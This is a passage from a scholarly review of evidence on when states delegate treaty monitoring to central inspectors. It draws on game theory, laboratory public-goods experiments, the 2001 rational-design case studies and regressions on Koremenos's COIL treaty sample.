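A state also has less reason to inspect when the harm from cheating is spread across many states. Suppose the same harm of 10 falls equally on ten states. Each loses 1 from undiscovered cheating, so a state deciding for itself would pay 1 for a visit only if it were certain to find a violation. Each would also prefer that another state pay. A body acting for all ten counts the whole harm, so it finds a visit worthwhile once the chance of cheating reaches 10%.

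The inspector has to visit more often if each visit is less likely to reveal cheating. If a visit reveals cheating only half the time, the inspector must visit 40% of the time to deter it. If a visit reveals cheating less than one time in five, even constant visits won't deter a state with these payoffs. The game leaves out the trade-off between transparency and security.

### Experiments with noisy information

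Governments don't assign inspectors to treaties at random, so it is hard to tell from treaty records how the same parties would have behaved with different information. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the payoffs fixed and change only what the players see.

Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared three kinds of monitoring in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma at New York University. After each round, a match had a 90% chance of continuing. Players earned 42.2 points on average if both cooperated and 19.8 if both cheated. A player who cheated a cooperative partner earned 50.2, and the partner earned 11.8. In one group, 66 players saw exactly what their partner had done. In another, 68 players saw signals about both players' choices, each wrong 10% of the time, and knew that their partner saw the same signals. The remaining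 72 players each saw only a signal about their partner's choice, with the same error rate.

The group with private signals cooperated as often as the group with perfect information, although theory suggests it should have struggled, for the reasons given above. In the last four matches, players chose to cooperate 46% of the time with perfect information, 58% with shared, slightly noisy signals and 46% with private ones. Only the difference between perfect information and shared signals was statistically significant.

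They managed this by being more lenient when signals were noisy. With perfect information, players using the most common cooperative strategies punished a partner after one defection. With noisy signals of either kind, players tended not to punish after a single bad signal. If all the players with shared signals had punished permanently after the first bad signal, they would have kept only about 37% of the possible gain from cooperation. In the 2019 published version, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that these changes in strategy reduce the efficiency lost to noise.

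This is evidence against the claim that cooperation needs a shared finding, but cooperation was easy to sustain in this experiment. A player gained only 8 points by cheating a cooperative partner, but lost more than 22 points a round if cooperation collapsed. By the formula above, permanent punishment could sustain cooperation with a *d* of just 0.26 under perfect observation, or 0.35 with the shared noisy signals. The players' 90% chance of another round, which serves as *d* here, was far above both. The groups might behave differently in an experiment with a stronger temptation to cheat, or with signals that missed most cheating. Other experiments that added a small amount of noise to shared information have had mixed results. Aoyagi and colleagues cite one in which cooperation rose and another in which it fell.

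Private information harms cooperation more when players change partners. John Duffy and Jack Ochs ran an experiment in which group members met a different partner each round and saw only what happened in their own pair. In theory, cooperation could have survived, because a single defection would spread distrust through the group and so hurt the defector. But the players couldn't sustain it, and in later experiments it lasted only in very small groups. These players had no equivalent of the law merchant's records. Governments are much less anonymous and can usually find out how a state has treated others.

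Cartels offer some evidence from outside the laboratory. Firms that secretly agree to keep prices high can't ask a court to enforce the deal, and each is tempted to undercut the rest. Aoyagi and colleagues review research finding that joint sales agencies and industry associations help cartels by collecting and circulating information. Producers of citric acid, lysine and vitamins went to great lengths to share sales figures with one another. These firms relied on each other's promises, and they valued shared information enough to produce it despite some legal risk.

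### The cost of false accusations

Aoyagi's players could punish a partner only by refusing to cooperate. States also have more direct penalties, such as sanctions, which can make mistakes more harmful. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) tested direct penalties in *Imperfect public monitoring with costly punishment*, using a public goods game, in which members of a group choose between keeping their money and contributing it to a common fund. The 339 students they recruited in Australia played in groups of three for 50 rounds.

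In each round, each member of a three-person group had 20 tokens and had to keep or contribute all of them. Each contribution earned every member 10 points. Each player therefore made 30 points if all three contributed and 20 if nobody did, but any individual gained by keeping the tokens. In half of the groups, everyone saw accurate records of who had contributed. In the others, the records wrongly listed a contributor as a free-rider 10% of the time, but never listed a free-rider as a contributor.

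Some groups could not punish anyone. In a second set of groups, a player could pay one point to take three from someone else, and in a third set, one point took away six, with no limit on the loss. Average earnings per round, after the costs of punishment, were as follows.

| Punishment available | Accurate records | 10% false accusations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.80 | 22.02 |
| Standard (1 point takes away 3) | 23.66 | 19.10 |
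| Strong (1 point takes away 6) | 25.45 | 23.48 |

Harsher punishment made the groups richer when records were accurate. When there were false accusations, standard punishment left players slightly worse off than if nobody had contributed or punished. That loss is statistically significant in Ambrus and Greiner's regressions, but not in a simpler comparison of the groups. Strong punishment raised contributions to 16 of 20 tokens, but the damage from punishing offset most of the benefit.

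Players who were punished after contributing were less likely to contribute in the next round. Punishment also did less to reform free-riders when the records were unreliable, perhaps because they expected to be punished even if they started contributing. The records showed every free-rider, so missed violations can't explain the loss. In the model's terms, *p* was 1 for a lone free-rider, and raising *q* was enough to make punishment hurt the groups instead of helping them.

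Missed violations also matter. *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games* (Ambrus and Greiner, 2019) summarises a 2016 experiment in which Markussen, Putterman and Tyran compared the effects of missed free-riders and false accusations. Both errors undermined cooperation to a similar degree, but players given a choice disliked false accusations more. False alarms also do more harm in the model. Starting from perfect observation with *T* = 5, missing 10% of violations raises the minimum *d* from 0.50 to 0.53, while a 10% rate of false alarms raises it to 0.56. An inspectorate that governments will accept may therefore have to put accuracy ahead of the number of violations it reports.

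### Central punishers and central monitors

Giving one person the power to punish doesn't solve the problem of unreliable information. In *Monopolizing sanctioning power under noise eliminates perverse punishment* (Fischer and colleagues, 2016), groups interacted for 30 periods with imperfect information, and either all members could punish each other or only one member could punish. With a single punisher, the perverse punishment of people who had contributed stopped, but cooperation didn't increase.

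In their 2019 experiment, Ambrus and Greiner added a third arrangement, a majority vote. They assigned 480 students to groups of five for 20 rounds. Players punished each other individually, voted on whom to punish, or left the decision to one randomly chosen member, whom the researchers called a dictator. In half the groups, 10% of contributors again had a false record. Players would earn 50 points a round if nobody contributed or punished, and 75 if everyone contributed.

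With accurate records, groups that voted on punishment earned 65.2 points on average, compared with 53.7 under individual punishment and 49.6 under a dictator. With unreliable records, the figures were 58.0, 50.9 and 45.9. Voting worked better because a majority almost never supported attempts at revenge, so contributors were safer from punishment and free-riding was more clearly linked to it. Dictators punished more readily, and nobody could overrule them.

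All three arrangements used the same records, so the experiment did not test whether a central body would gather better ones. Its results are relevant to what should happen after an inspector reports. A treaty that lets members vote on the response to a finding partly resembles the most successful arrangement, though governments, unlike students in a laboratory, vote in blocs.

*How to Organize Monitoring and Punishment* (Goeschl, Haberl and Soldà, 2023) reports an online experiment that separated monitoring from punishment. Groups of four played five rounds. Each round, a player had 10 tokens, and every token contributed to the group returned 0.4 to each member. Anyone who contributed fewer than 8 tokens counted as non-compliant and could lose up to 6 from a deposit. In the decentralised version, each player chose whether to pay one token to learn what the others had contributed. In the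 centralised version, everyone had to pay. In both versions, monitoring revealed each player's contribution two thirds of the time and never falsely identified anyone as non-compliant. The paper's introduction reports 932 participants, but its account of the procedure reports that 1,452 completed the experiment.

Automatic punishment by a central mechanism produced the highest contributions and earnings, whether monitoring was central or decentralised. Without a credible punishment, neither kind of monitoring raised contributions. Central monitoring did not perform better overall than decentralised monitoring, and it left players with lower earnings because everyone paid for it in every round.

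This result is limited evidence against central inspectors because the experiment left out two of the main reasons for having one, better detection and a shared finding. Goeschl and colleagues made both kinds of monitoring equally accurate and gave everyone who paid the same findings. The experiment therefore compared compulsory fees with voluntary ones, and compulsory fees naturally cost more. The penalties were also too weak to deter a purely selfish player. Contributing nothing instead of 8 tokens saved 4.8 tokens, while the expected penalty under automatic punishment was two thirds of 6, or 4. Automatic punishment still worked, which suggests that some players complied for reasons other than money.

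How a group adopts monitoring can matter as much as which kind it adopts. Goeschl and colleagues describe an experiment by Gregory DeAngelo and Laura Gee in which peer monitoring and monitoring of the whole group worked equally well when the researchers imposed them. When the players had to agree to monitoring by a near-unanimous vote, peer monitoring did better. A member who plans to free-ride has a reason to vote against a system that watches everyone. States negotiating a treaty are in a similar position, since each can refuse to accept an inspector.

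Players will sometimes pay for better information. In an experiment reported in *Trigger-Happy or Precisionist* (Nicklisch, Putterman and Thöni, 2019), players received unreliable information about each other but could buy monitoring. Most who bought it then punished uncooperative behaviour, and efficiency improved substantially.

### When groups choose for themselves

In *Self-Organization for Collective Action*, Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2011) studied whether people would set up a central authority at all. They let groups of five in a public goods game vote on their own institutions. Each group played 28 periods and voted six times, each time between two of three options: no sanctions, informal sanctions that members imposed on one another, and formal sanctions that automatically fined anyone who kept tokens.

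Formal sanctions carried a fixed cost for every member, whether or not anyone was fined. This cost was 2 points per period for some groups and 8 for others, when full cooperation was worth 20 points more per player than complete free-riding. Fines were either 80% of the amount a player kept, which was enough to make contributing the selfish choice, or 40%, which was not.

A purely self-interested player should vote for formal sanctions that deter free-riding whether they cost 2 or 8, because the gain is 20. Most groups adopted them when they cost 2. When they cost 8, most groups preferred to have members punish each other informally, even if the formal fines would have deterred free-riding completely. Some groups chose informal sanctions in their last vote even when the formal ones were cheap and effective. Informal sanctions also became more popular as players gained experience.

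Governments may likewise refuse an institution that would leave them better off if they think a less burdensome arrangement would give them most of the benefit. But Markussen and colleagues always showed players exactly what everyone had contributed. Informal sanctions work best under those conditions, because nobody punishes the wrong person by mistake. The experiment therefore tested central enforcement only where cheating was visible, and a group that could not see who was cheating might have been willing to pay more for a central system.

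### From students to states

Most of the laboratory players were students who earned around 30 dollars each, but their behaviour is still useful evidence about mechanisms. Because researchers randomly assigned people to different kinds of information, they can be fairly confident that the information caused the differences in behaviour. If a theory implies that people can't cooperate with private evidence, and ordinary people do, the theory is missing something. A government that an inspector has wrongly accused could also easily feel the same resentment as contributors who were punished unfairly.

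The numerical results of these experiments don't carry over directly to governments. Most of the players could not talk to each other, while governments can ask for an explanation before they retaliate, invite a second inspection or offer evidence of their innocence. A 10% error rate that ruins cooperation among three students may therefore be harmless between two foreign ministries. On the other hand, a government's response to an accusation may depend on its legislature, its armed forces and the next election, none of which has a counterpart in the laboratory.

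Cheating in these experiments was also unusually simple. A player pressed a button, and the researchers fixed the chance that others would find out. A state can spend money on hiding a secret programme, so its chance of exposure depends partly on its own efforts, and the other parties don't know that chance. The monitors in these experiments also couldn't take bribes, and the players couldn't refuse to let an inspector in.

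The largest difference is how much harm a single undetected violation can do. Leniency worked well for Aoyagi's players because a player whose partner cheated lost about 30 points and then played another round. An importing country that overlooks one doubtful tariff is in a similar position. A state that overlooks one sign of a secret weapons programme may not get another chance, so it has less room for leniency and a greater need for evidence that is right the first time.

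## Case studies: the first tests of the theory

The journal *International Organization* devoted its autumn 2001 issue to the rational-design conjectures, with eight studies on environmental agreements, commercial arbitration, nineteenth-century trade deals, European trade and payments after the Second World War, civil aviation, escape clauses in trade agreements, the enlargement of NATO, and prisoners of war. The issue's editors, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), tallied the results in *Rational Design*. None of the eight studies dealt with an arms inspectorate or a technical standards body, the kinds of cases for which the theory makes its clearest predictions about inspectors.

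### The editors' tally

The editors asked each contributor to assess the conjectures most directly relevant to their case and pay particular attention to any that failed. They then graded the findings. The results for the four conjectures on centralisation follow.

| Centralisation increases with | Cases | Supported | Weakly supported | Not supported, with qualification | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
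| **Uncertainty about behaviour (C1)** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Uncertainty about the state of the world (C2)** | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Number of actors (C3)** | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Severity of the enforcement problem (C4)** | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Eight of these twelve findings clearly support the theory. Across all sixteen conjectures, the editors counted nearly 70% of the findings as strongly positive and about 11% as strongly negative. In the abstract of *Rational Design*, they say the theory did best on flexibility and centralisation.

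The percentages are not success rates, because the contributors were part of the project they were testing and concentrated on some conjectures while passing over others. The editors warn that where nobody discussed a conjecture, states may have faced the problem without building the predicted institution, though the editors knew of no such case. Researchers can use a few chosen cases to show that a mechanism has operated somewhere or that a conjecture fails as a general rule, but they need a broader sample of treaties to show how often hidden cheating leads states to create a central monitor.

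The editors expected states with a severe enforcement problem to restrict membership to keep out cheats. All three studies in the issue that examined this conjecture contradicted it. These negative findings carry more weight because they come from researchers sympathetic to the theory. The editors say they wrote the conjectures before the case studies began, and so did not fit them to the results.

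The editors later dropped two conjectures, one of which concerned the effect of distribution problems on centralisation. They dropped that one because they found its derivation poorly grounded, and they mention in a footnote that it also had weak empirical support. We would expect weak support if disagreement over rules doesn't lead states to centralise. But the published tally has no row for this conjecture, so readers can't see which cases counted against it. The special issue is therefore poor evidence that states with only a distribution problem can do without a central monitor.

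### Strong temptations without an international enforcer

C4, on the severity of the enforcement problem, had the most tests and the most mixed results. States did not hand power to an international organisation in either of its two clear successes.

One of the two case studies, Walter Mattli's *Private Justice in a Global Economy*, compares ways for companies to settle international commercial disputes, including national courts and private bodies such as the International Court of Arbitration. Like the traders at medieval fairs, firms that may never deal with each other again have little reason to be honest. Mattli argues that a central arbitration body can help by setting procedures, collecting information and giving the final ruling. It hears the disputes that firms bring to it, so it is closer to a judge than to an inspector.

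The other success is Thomas Oatley's study of the European Payments Union, which settled debts between European countries after the war. Koremenos and colleagues note that the central actor was essentially the United States. It supplied the hard currency and gained further influence by attaching conditions to its aid.

The weak support for C4 comes from Ronald Mitchell and Patricia Keilbach's *Situation Structure and Institutional Design*, which covers whaling, ozone-depleting chemicals and pollution of the Rhine. The paper distinguishes symmetric harm, which every state both causes and suffers, from asymmetric harm, which some states cause and others suffer. States with a symmetric problem are in something like the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, since each can threaten to resume polluting if the others do.

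That threat is useless on a river. A factory upstream saves money by dumping its waste, and the downstream state bears the harm. The downstream state can't retaliate in kind, because its own waste flows away from the polluter. Expelling the polluter from the agreement would defeat the purpose, which explains why the conjecture about restricting membership failed here. An upstream state also won't willingly join a treaty whose main effect is to penalise it. The downstream state can instead pay for cleaner water.

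Suppose that dumping saves the upstream state 4 and costs the downstream state 10. If the downstream state pays 6 for clean water, the upstream state is 2 better off than if it dumped, and the downstream state is 4 better off. But the upstream state would gain 10 if it took the money and dumped anyway, so the downstream state will want proof of clean water before each instalment.

When a downstream state pays an upstream state not to pollute a river, the upstream state has a strong temptation to cheat. But the downstream state can often detect cheating itself by testing the water at the border, and it can then stop paying, so the two states don't need a central inspector. An inspector would be more useful with several states upstream, because a test at the border would show that someone had polluted the river without showing which state did it.

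Mitchell and Keilbach also point out that states in exchanges like this may prefer specific, binding rules to flexible ones, because each side's benefit depends on the other doing exactly what it promised. Precise terms probably also make compliance easier to check.

Other accounts explain these designs about as well. Dai's theory would also predict little central monitoring on a river like this. A realist could add that the terms of the bargain depend on power, since a strong victim can threaten the polluter and a weak one has to pay it. Koremenos and colleagues concede that their framework needs a fuller treatment of power.

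### Neutral monitors in prison camps

*The Institutional Features of the Prisoners of War Treaties* (Morrow, 2001) covers monitoring more fully than the other studies. The treaties, chiefly the Geneva Conventions, set standards for matters such as prisoners' food, discipline and work.

Governments have reasons to break the rules on treating prisoners of war. Decent treatment costs money, and prisoners can provide forced labour and military information. A government may even mistreat prisoners to make its own soldiers fight harder, because soldiers who expect the enemy to take revenge are less willing to surrender.

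Violations are also hard to see, because the prisoners are behind enemy lines. In the Second World War, Japan refused the Red Cross access to the American and Commonwealth soldiers it captured in the first months of the Pacific war. Their governments took months, and sometimes years, to find out how Japan was treating the prisoners. Even a prisoner's death doesn't prove that the captor broke the rules, because some American prisoners died when American submarines sank the Japanese ships carrying them.

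The treaties provide for neutral monitors. Each side has a "protecting power", a neutral state that represents it on the other side's territory. The protecting power's representatives list the prisoners, pass on their mail and check conditions in the camps. The Red Cross also does much of this work, especially when one side has trouble finding a protecting power.

Enforcement stays with the countries at war, which rely mainly on reciprocity. After the Dieppe Raid in 1942, the Germans found that Canadian soldiers had broken the rules by tying the hands of some German prisoners. Germany responded by tying the hands of Commonwealth prisoners, and the British then took similar measures against German prisoners. Morrow argues that states should avoid feuds like this by overlooking small violations and responding only to large ones, as many players did in Aoyagi's experiment.

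Morrow concludes that the case supports C1, because the warring parties let others collect the information, but not C4, because they keep enforcement for themselves. On C1, though, he writes that giving the task to neutral parties matters more than centralising it. The two sides can have different protecting powers, with the Red Cross working alongside them. The case is therefore good evidence that states want neutral monitors when they can't see for themselves, but weaker evidence that they want a single inspector.

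The battlefield is a harder case for C1. Prisoners are most likely to die between trying to surrender and reaching a holding area. Commanders see little of what happens there, and soldiers rarely report their own crimes. On its own, C1 would predict more centralisation here than in the camps, but there is less, with each army disciplining its own soldiers. Morrow attributes this to the danger neutral observers would face and the amount they would have to watch. In the terms of the earlier model, an observer can raise *p*, the chance that cheating is reported, in a camp but hardly at all in a battle. Hidden cheating therefore gives states a reason to appoint an inspector only if the inspector could detect it.

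Whether the monitors improved treatment is less clear. Morrow compares death rates in captivity during the Second World War.

| Prisoners | Captor | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | Germany | around 60% |
| American and Commonwealth | Japan | 27% |
| German | Soviet Union | 15–33% |
| American and Commonwealth | Germany | 4% |
| German | United States and Commonwealth | under 1% |

Neither the Soviet Union nor Japan was a party to the 1929 convention on prisoners of war. Prisoners' death rates were far lower where both sides were parties, and Morrow takes joint membership as a strong signal that both will generally comply. But he also argues that ratification screens out some states that don't intend to follow the rules, so the low death rates may partly reflect which states joined rather than what the monitors did. Joining also didn't guarantee compliance, since Iran and Iraq both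 broke the rules widely when they fought each other as members.

Ideology also explains some of the contrast. Given Nazi racial policy, we would expect Germany to treat Soviet prisoners worse than American ones with or without a treaty. The United States generally followed the rules for its few Japanese prisoners even though Japan did not reciprocate. A commitment to treating prisoners decently explains this better than fear of retaliation does.

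Morrow's later book, *Order within Anarchy*, provides broader evidence from a statistical study of the laws of war in the twentieth century. He finds that joint ratification strengthens both compliance and reciprocity. However, states that ratify the prisoner of war treaties accept the standards and the monitors together, so the effect of ratification may not come from monitoring.

### Rival explanations and reading backwards

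In *Driving with the Rearview Mirror*, an outside response in the same issue, international relations theorist Alexander Wendt called the project impressive on its own terms but objected that it didn't address alternative explanations. Some of these compete with rational design, while others are compatible with it but point to deeper causes. Japan's military doctrine that soldiers who surrendered were as good as dead competes with the treaty as an explanation of how Japan treated prisoners, but it may also be one of the deeper reasons Japan stayed outside the treaty.

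Koremenos and colleagues deliberately did not ask contributors to test rival theories. They argued that a conjecture can be checked against evidence without a rival, and that several theories may each explain part of the same institution. They also expected critics to accuse them of rigging the comparison if they set out a rival theory themselves and it lost.

This is a fair defence of the negative findings, since no rival theory was needed to show that the conjecture about restricting membership failed. It is weaker for the positive findings, because a successful prediction is poor evidence for a theory when its competitors predict the same thing. The most useful cases would be ones where the theories make different predictions, such as conduct that is secret but not tempting, and the special issue has no clear example.

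Wendt suggested that on issues such as human rights, states follow their sense of what is right and so prefer rigid rules. The editors replied with figures from a random sample of 149 agreements, in which 24% of human rights agreements had escape clauses, compared with 5.4% of economic ones. These figures are evidence against Wendt's claim about rigidity, but they don't address monitoring.

Another objection associated with Wendt is that researchers may infer states' purposes from the institutions they ended up with, assuming that if an institution turns out to be useful, states created it for that use. Morrow comes close to this when he reasons that an institution would not last if states could replace it with one that left some of them better off and none worse off. By that reasoning, almost any institution that survives will look well designed.

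As a precaution, he works out from existing models what a rational system should look like before he describes the real one, and he compares it with alternatives. But he already knew what the treaties contained, so this is not a prediction. Governments renegotiated the treaties after each world war to take account of what had happened, which is better evidence of purpose. Records of what the negotiators feared and which designs they rejected would be better still.

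### What counts as centralised

The clearest example of a central inspector in the special issue counts against C1. John Richards studied the "Bermuda" system that governed international aviation after the Second World War. Governments settled routes and passenger numbers in bilateral agreements, and the airlines' association, the International Air Transport Association (IATA), set the fares, which required unanimous agreement on major routes. As in other cartels, each member could gain by secretly undercutting the rest. IATA employed inspectors who checked that airlines charged the agreed fares and fined those that didn't.

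This looks like what C1 predicts, but Richards argues that states dealt with uncertainty mainly by keeping control over decisions rather than centralising them, and the editors recorded a qualified negative for C1. Koremenos and colleagues admit that it is hard to tell whether the Bermuda institutions were centralised. They were centralised for fares but not for routes, and a researcher interested in inspectors would probably have counted the case as support.

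The editors are also inconsistent about what Richards found on C2. Their table counts his result as a qualified negative, but later in the article they describe him as silent on that conjecture. This affects their totals, because they report fourteen tests involving uncertainty, thirteen of them confirmations, while their table contains fifteen.

Morrow's case has a similar ambiguity. When each army punishes its own soldiers, enforcement is decentralised among the states at war, and Morrow counts this against C4. But for the soldiers, the punishment comes from a central authority, and earlier in the same article Morrow says the arrangement follows C4's logic.

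In 2003 the political scientist John Duffield objected that the project had no rules for measuring its variables. Unlike Wendt, he judged the project on its own terms, as a rationalist attempt to explain why institutions differ. Without fixed rules, two careful researchers could reach opposite conclusions about conjecture C1 from the IATA case. There were only three findings on C1, so changing one would turn a mixed record into a perfect one.

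Duffield also objected that the project defined institutions too narrowly. Its definition covers treaties and other explicit arrangements but leaves out tacit ones, which can restrain people even in war. On parts of the western front in the First World War, opposing soldiers followed an unspoken rule of live and let live, although their commanders tried to stop it. A study that leaves out such cases may exaggerate how much cooperation depends on formal institutions.

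Koremenos and Snidal replied to Duffield the same year in *Moving Forward, One Step at a Time*, defending the project as the start of a longer programme of research. That is a reasonable answer to the complaint about definitions, at least for inspectors. States can hardly admit foreign inspectors without an explicit agreement, so a study of explicit agreements will cover the inspectors that exist. The complaint has more force against the claim that cooperation would fail without an inspector, because tacit arrangements are among the cases that could disprove it.

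The measurement objection weakens the 2001 tally more. Koremenos and colleagues had already conceded that their idea of centralisation was very broad, and they left separating the tasks it covers to future work. The tasks don't always go together. Members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the WTO, bargained centrally for decades before they created a more comprehensive organisation. The eight clear successes for centralisation therefore can't be counted as successes for monitoring, let alone for inspectors. Koremenos later addressed the problem with the Continent of International Law (COIL), a random sample of treaties in which coders record each feature by set rules.

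## Treaty data: what predicts delegated monitoring

Koremenos drew the COIL agreements at random from the United Nations Treaty Series, where states register their treaties. In *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book on the project, Koremenos (2016) puts the number of agreements and updates in force at nearly 200,000. Most of the agreements in the series are obscure. Her sample includes a convention on locusts, an exchange of letters between Norway and Sweden about salmon in a lake, and an agreement between the United States and Ecuador on educational exchanges.

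Obscure agreements help test what predicts delegated monitoring. If states pay for a monitor only when they need one, many agreements should have neither a monitor nor a need for one, and a researcher who studied only famous treaties would miss them.

### How COIL codes a treaty

Koremenos sampled treaties within four fields. The version of the sample in Koremenos and Raustiala's 2010 draft has 235 agreements: 103 economic, 47 security, 43 environmental and 42 human rights. The final version has 234. Because she chose the fields first, their shares of the sample don't match their shares of all treaties, so an average across the whole sample is not an estimate for treaties in general.

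One group of coders recorded each agreement's provisions, and a separate group judged what problems the states had faced. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), a working paper with the same title as the later book, lists the possible problems, which include enforcement, distribution, commitment, coordination and three kinds of uncertainty. An agreement can have several. Enforcement and distribution have separate codes, so researchers could in principle compare their effects.

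Most of the coders had nine to twelve months of training. At least two worked on each agreement independently, and on average they disagreed on about 15 of 375 questions, or 4%. They then settled the differences by rereading the text. These procedures largely answer Duffield's complaint that the 2001 project had no rules for measurement. But the 4% is an average, and coders may have disagreed more often on the few questions that call for judgement, such as whether states had reason to cheat.

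Separating the two groups matters because a coder who had just read about an inspectorate might conclude that the states feared cheating. But the separation can't be complete, because anyone who researches the background to the Non-Proliferation Treaty will soon learn that it has inspectors.

### Who does the monitoring

Of the 235 agreements, 134 (57%) set up some system for monitoring compliance, which may be only self-reporting. The table shows that this share varies widely by subject. The last four columns give the percentage of all agreements on a subject that use each kind of monitor, and one agreement can use several.

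| Subject | Agreements with monitoring | Member states | Body created by the agreement | Existing international organisation | Others, mostly firms and individuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agricultural commodities** | 20 of 25 | 76% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| **Disarmament** | 8 of 9 | 67% | 33% | 56% | 0% |
| **Environment** | 20 of 41 | 42% | 23% | 19% | 2% |
| **Finance** | 11 of 26 | 31% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
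| **Human rights** | 25 of 43 | 50% | 31% | 36% | 0% |
| **Investment** | 29 of 42 | 7% | 2% | 2% | 67% |
| **Monetary matters** | 0 of 11 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Other security** | 21 of 38 | 53% | 3% | 13% | 3% |

(The draft's breakdown by subject differs from its breakdown by field by an agreement or two.)

Few of these agreements have a central inspector in the strict sense. The draft also records who gathers compliance data and, where states report on themselves, who verifies the reports. Its percentages correspond to 18 agreements in which an international body gathers the data and another 9 in which one verifies states' reports. These 27 agreements make up 11% of the sample. Eleven concern human rights, eight the environment, four economics and four security.

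Even that count is rough, because it may include bodies made up of the parties' own delegates, which aren't separate from their governments. It could also miss an inspectorate whose treaty uses different wording, since the draft gives these details only for the 76 agreements that explicitly provide for collecting compliance data.

On-site inspection appears in 25 agreements, 15 of them on security. For at least 11 of those 15, the draft records no international body that gathers or verifies data, so the states presumably inspect each other. Secrecy may be the reason, because the list of treaties shows that at least nine of the 15 protect secret or sensitive information that one government shares with another. The government sharing the information may want to see how its partner stores it, and a third-party inspector would be another outsider with access.

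The draft also distinguishes fire alarms, which rely on complaints, from regular checks. Of the investment agreements with monitoring, 93% rely on complaints alone. Raustiala's continuum of observability would predict this, since mistreated investors know they have been mistreated. Koremenos and Raustiala also offer a different explanation, that a state as a whole loses little when another government breaks a promise about investment or finance. The two explanations fit investment treaties equally well. The draft doesn't measure who can see a violation, so it doesn't test the continuum directly.

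### The two tests

Koremenos and Raustiala ran two regressions on 232 of the agreements, one to find what makes an agreement more likely to have any monitoring and the other to find what makes it more likely to have delegated monitoring. Both use a probit model, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, and control for the agreement's field and number of parties.

The main explanatory variable is whether the coders found high uncertainty about behaviour. The second, "other cooperation problems", is whether they found any of the four problems that give states a reason to defect. The third is the interaction of the two, which allows uncertainty to have a different effect when states also have a reason to defect. The draft then gives the predicted chance of monitoring for an otherwise average agreement.

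| | Low uncertainty about behaviour | High uncertainty about behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Any monitoring, no other problems** | 44.2% | 91.9% |
| **Any monitoring, other problems present** | 47.3% | 84.7% |
| **Delegated monitoring, no other problems** | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| **Delegated monitoring, other problems present** | 32.5% | 71.2% |

Hidden behaviour has a large effect on whether an agreement has any monitoring, while reasons to defect have almost none. Both increases in the top half of the table are statistically significant. States that can't see what their partners are doing seem to want information whether or not anyone is tempted to cheat. This result is closer to the original conjecture C1 than to the refined theory, although the monitoring here may be only a duty to report.

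On its own, hidden behaviour raises the predicted chance of delegated monitoring by only five percentage points, which is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.646). When other problems are also present, it raises the chance by almost 39 points (*p* = 0.001). Koremenos and Raustiala conclude that hidden behaviour leads states to give up control of monitoring only when there is also a reason to worry about defection.

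The tests leave much unexplained. Even where behaviour is easy to observe, the predicted chance of some monitoring is close to half. The first model classifies 59.5% or 67.2% of agreements correctly, depending on the cut-off, while guessing that every agreement had monitoring would be right 57% of the time. The second model classifies about 71% correctly.

### Large treaties delegate more

The number of parties has a strong effect on delegated monitoring, as C3 predicts. Its effect on monitoring in general is weaker and falls just short of significance (*p* = 0.101).

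The draft gives one example, in which hidden behaviour and other problems are both present. The predicted chance of delegation is 63.4% with two parties and 71.2% at the sample's average. This comparison understates how much the number of parties matters, because the average is low. The model uses the logarithm of the number of parties, and the published figures imply that the average logarithm corresponds to fewer than four states. The table below uses the draft's coefficients to extend the calculation to larger agreements.

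| Predicted chance of delegated monitoring | 2 parties | 10 parties | 100 parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither problem** | 10% | 24% | 54% |
| **Hidden behaviour only** | 15% | 31% | 62% |
| **Other problems only** | 25% | 46% | 76% |
| **Both** | 63% | 82% | 96% |

The figures for 100 parties are rough because they lie at the edge of the data. They suggest that a treaty with a hundred members and no special reason to fear cheating is about as likely to have a delegated monitor as a bilateral treaty with both problems. A large treaty may have a monitoring body mainly because someone has to collect a hundred reports, so the body's existence does not show that the members distrusted one another.

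The effects of distrust and the number of members are also hard to separate. Large treaties have more members whose aims the others don't know, and they are more likely to create organisations for reasons other than monitoring. An existing organisation can then take on monitoring with little extra effort.

### What the tests leave mixed together

Koremenos and Raustiala label their results section "very preliminary", and the draft breaks off before its conclusions. The results are still the most direct evidence for the refined theory.

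The variable for other problems combines enforcement problems, commitment problems, uncertainty about preferences and uncertainty about the state of the world. An agreement scores the same whether it has one of these or all four. The increase from 32.5% to 71.2% could therefore come mainly from agreements in which each party gains by cheating, or from those that an unexpected shock might upset. The rational-design argument for an inspector depends on the enforcement problem, but the draft doesn't estimate that problem's effect separately.

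The regressions don't include distribution problems, so they don't test the prediction that disagreement over rules creates no demand for a monitor. Agreements with none of the four problems have little delegated monitoring, and some of them may involve a dispute over terms. But this group also includes foreign aid and scientific cooperation, where there is little to dispute. Agreements with a distribution problem can also fall outside this group if they have an enforcement problem as well. To test the prediction, a researcher would need to add distribution to the model, using the codes in COIL, and see whether it had any effect.

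The claim that the two problems work together is also less secure than it appears from the predicted percentages. The interaction term, which tests the claim directly, is positive but not significant (*p* = 0.146). If there were no true interaction, an estimate at least that far from zero would still turn up about 15% of the time. Setting the term's coefficient to zero and leaving the others the same would lower the predicted chance of delegation with both problems from 71% to about 40%.

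The estimated effect of hidden behaviour on its own is not statistically significant, but the estimate is so imprecise that this is only weak evidence of no effect. Within the 95% margin of error on that coefficient alone, hidden behaviour could raise the chance of delegation from 15% to about 53% or lower it to about 4%. The data are consistent with the refined theory, but they don't rule out C1's simpler claim that hidden behaviour leads to centralisation by itself.

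Counting firms and individuals as outside monitors is a more familiar problem. In economics, private parties monitor 27% of agreements, while international organisations and bodies created by the agreement together monitor at most 10%. So most of what the draft counts as delegation in economics is an investor's right to sue.

This may not favour the theory. The coders recorded three of the four other problems for the investment treaty between the United Kingdom and Bangladesh, but no uncertainty about behaviour. If they coded most investment treaties this way, the lawsuits raise the 32.5% figure for agreements with a reason to defect but no uncertainty about behaviour. Removing the lawsuits would lower that figure and could make the effect of hidden behaviour look larger. It could also remove the evidence that a reason to defect leads to delegation by itself. Finding out would require a new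 analysis of the data with private suits in a separate category.

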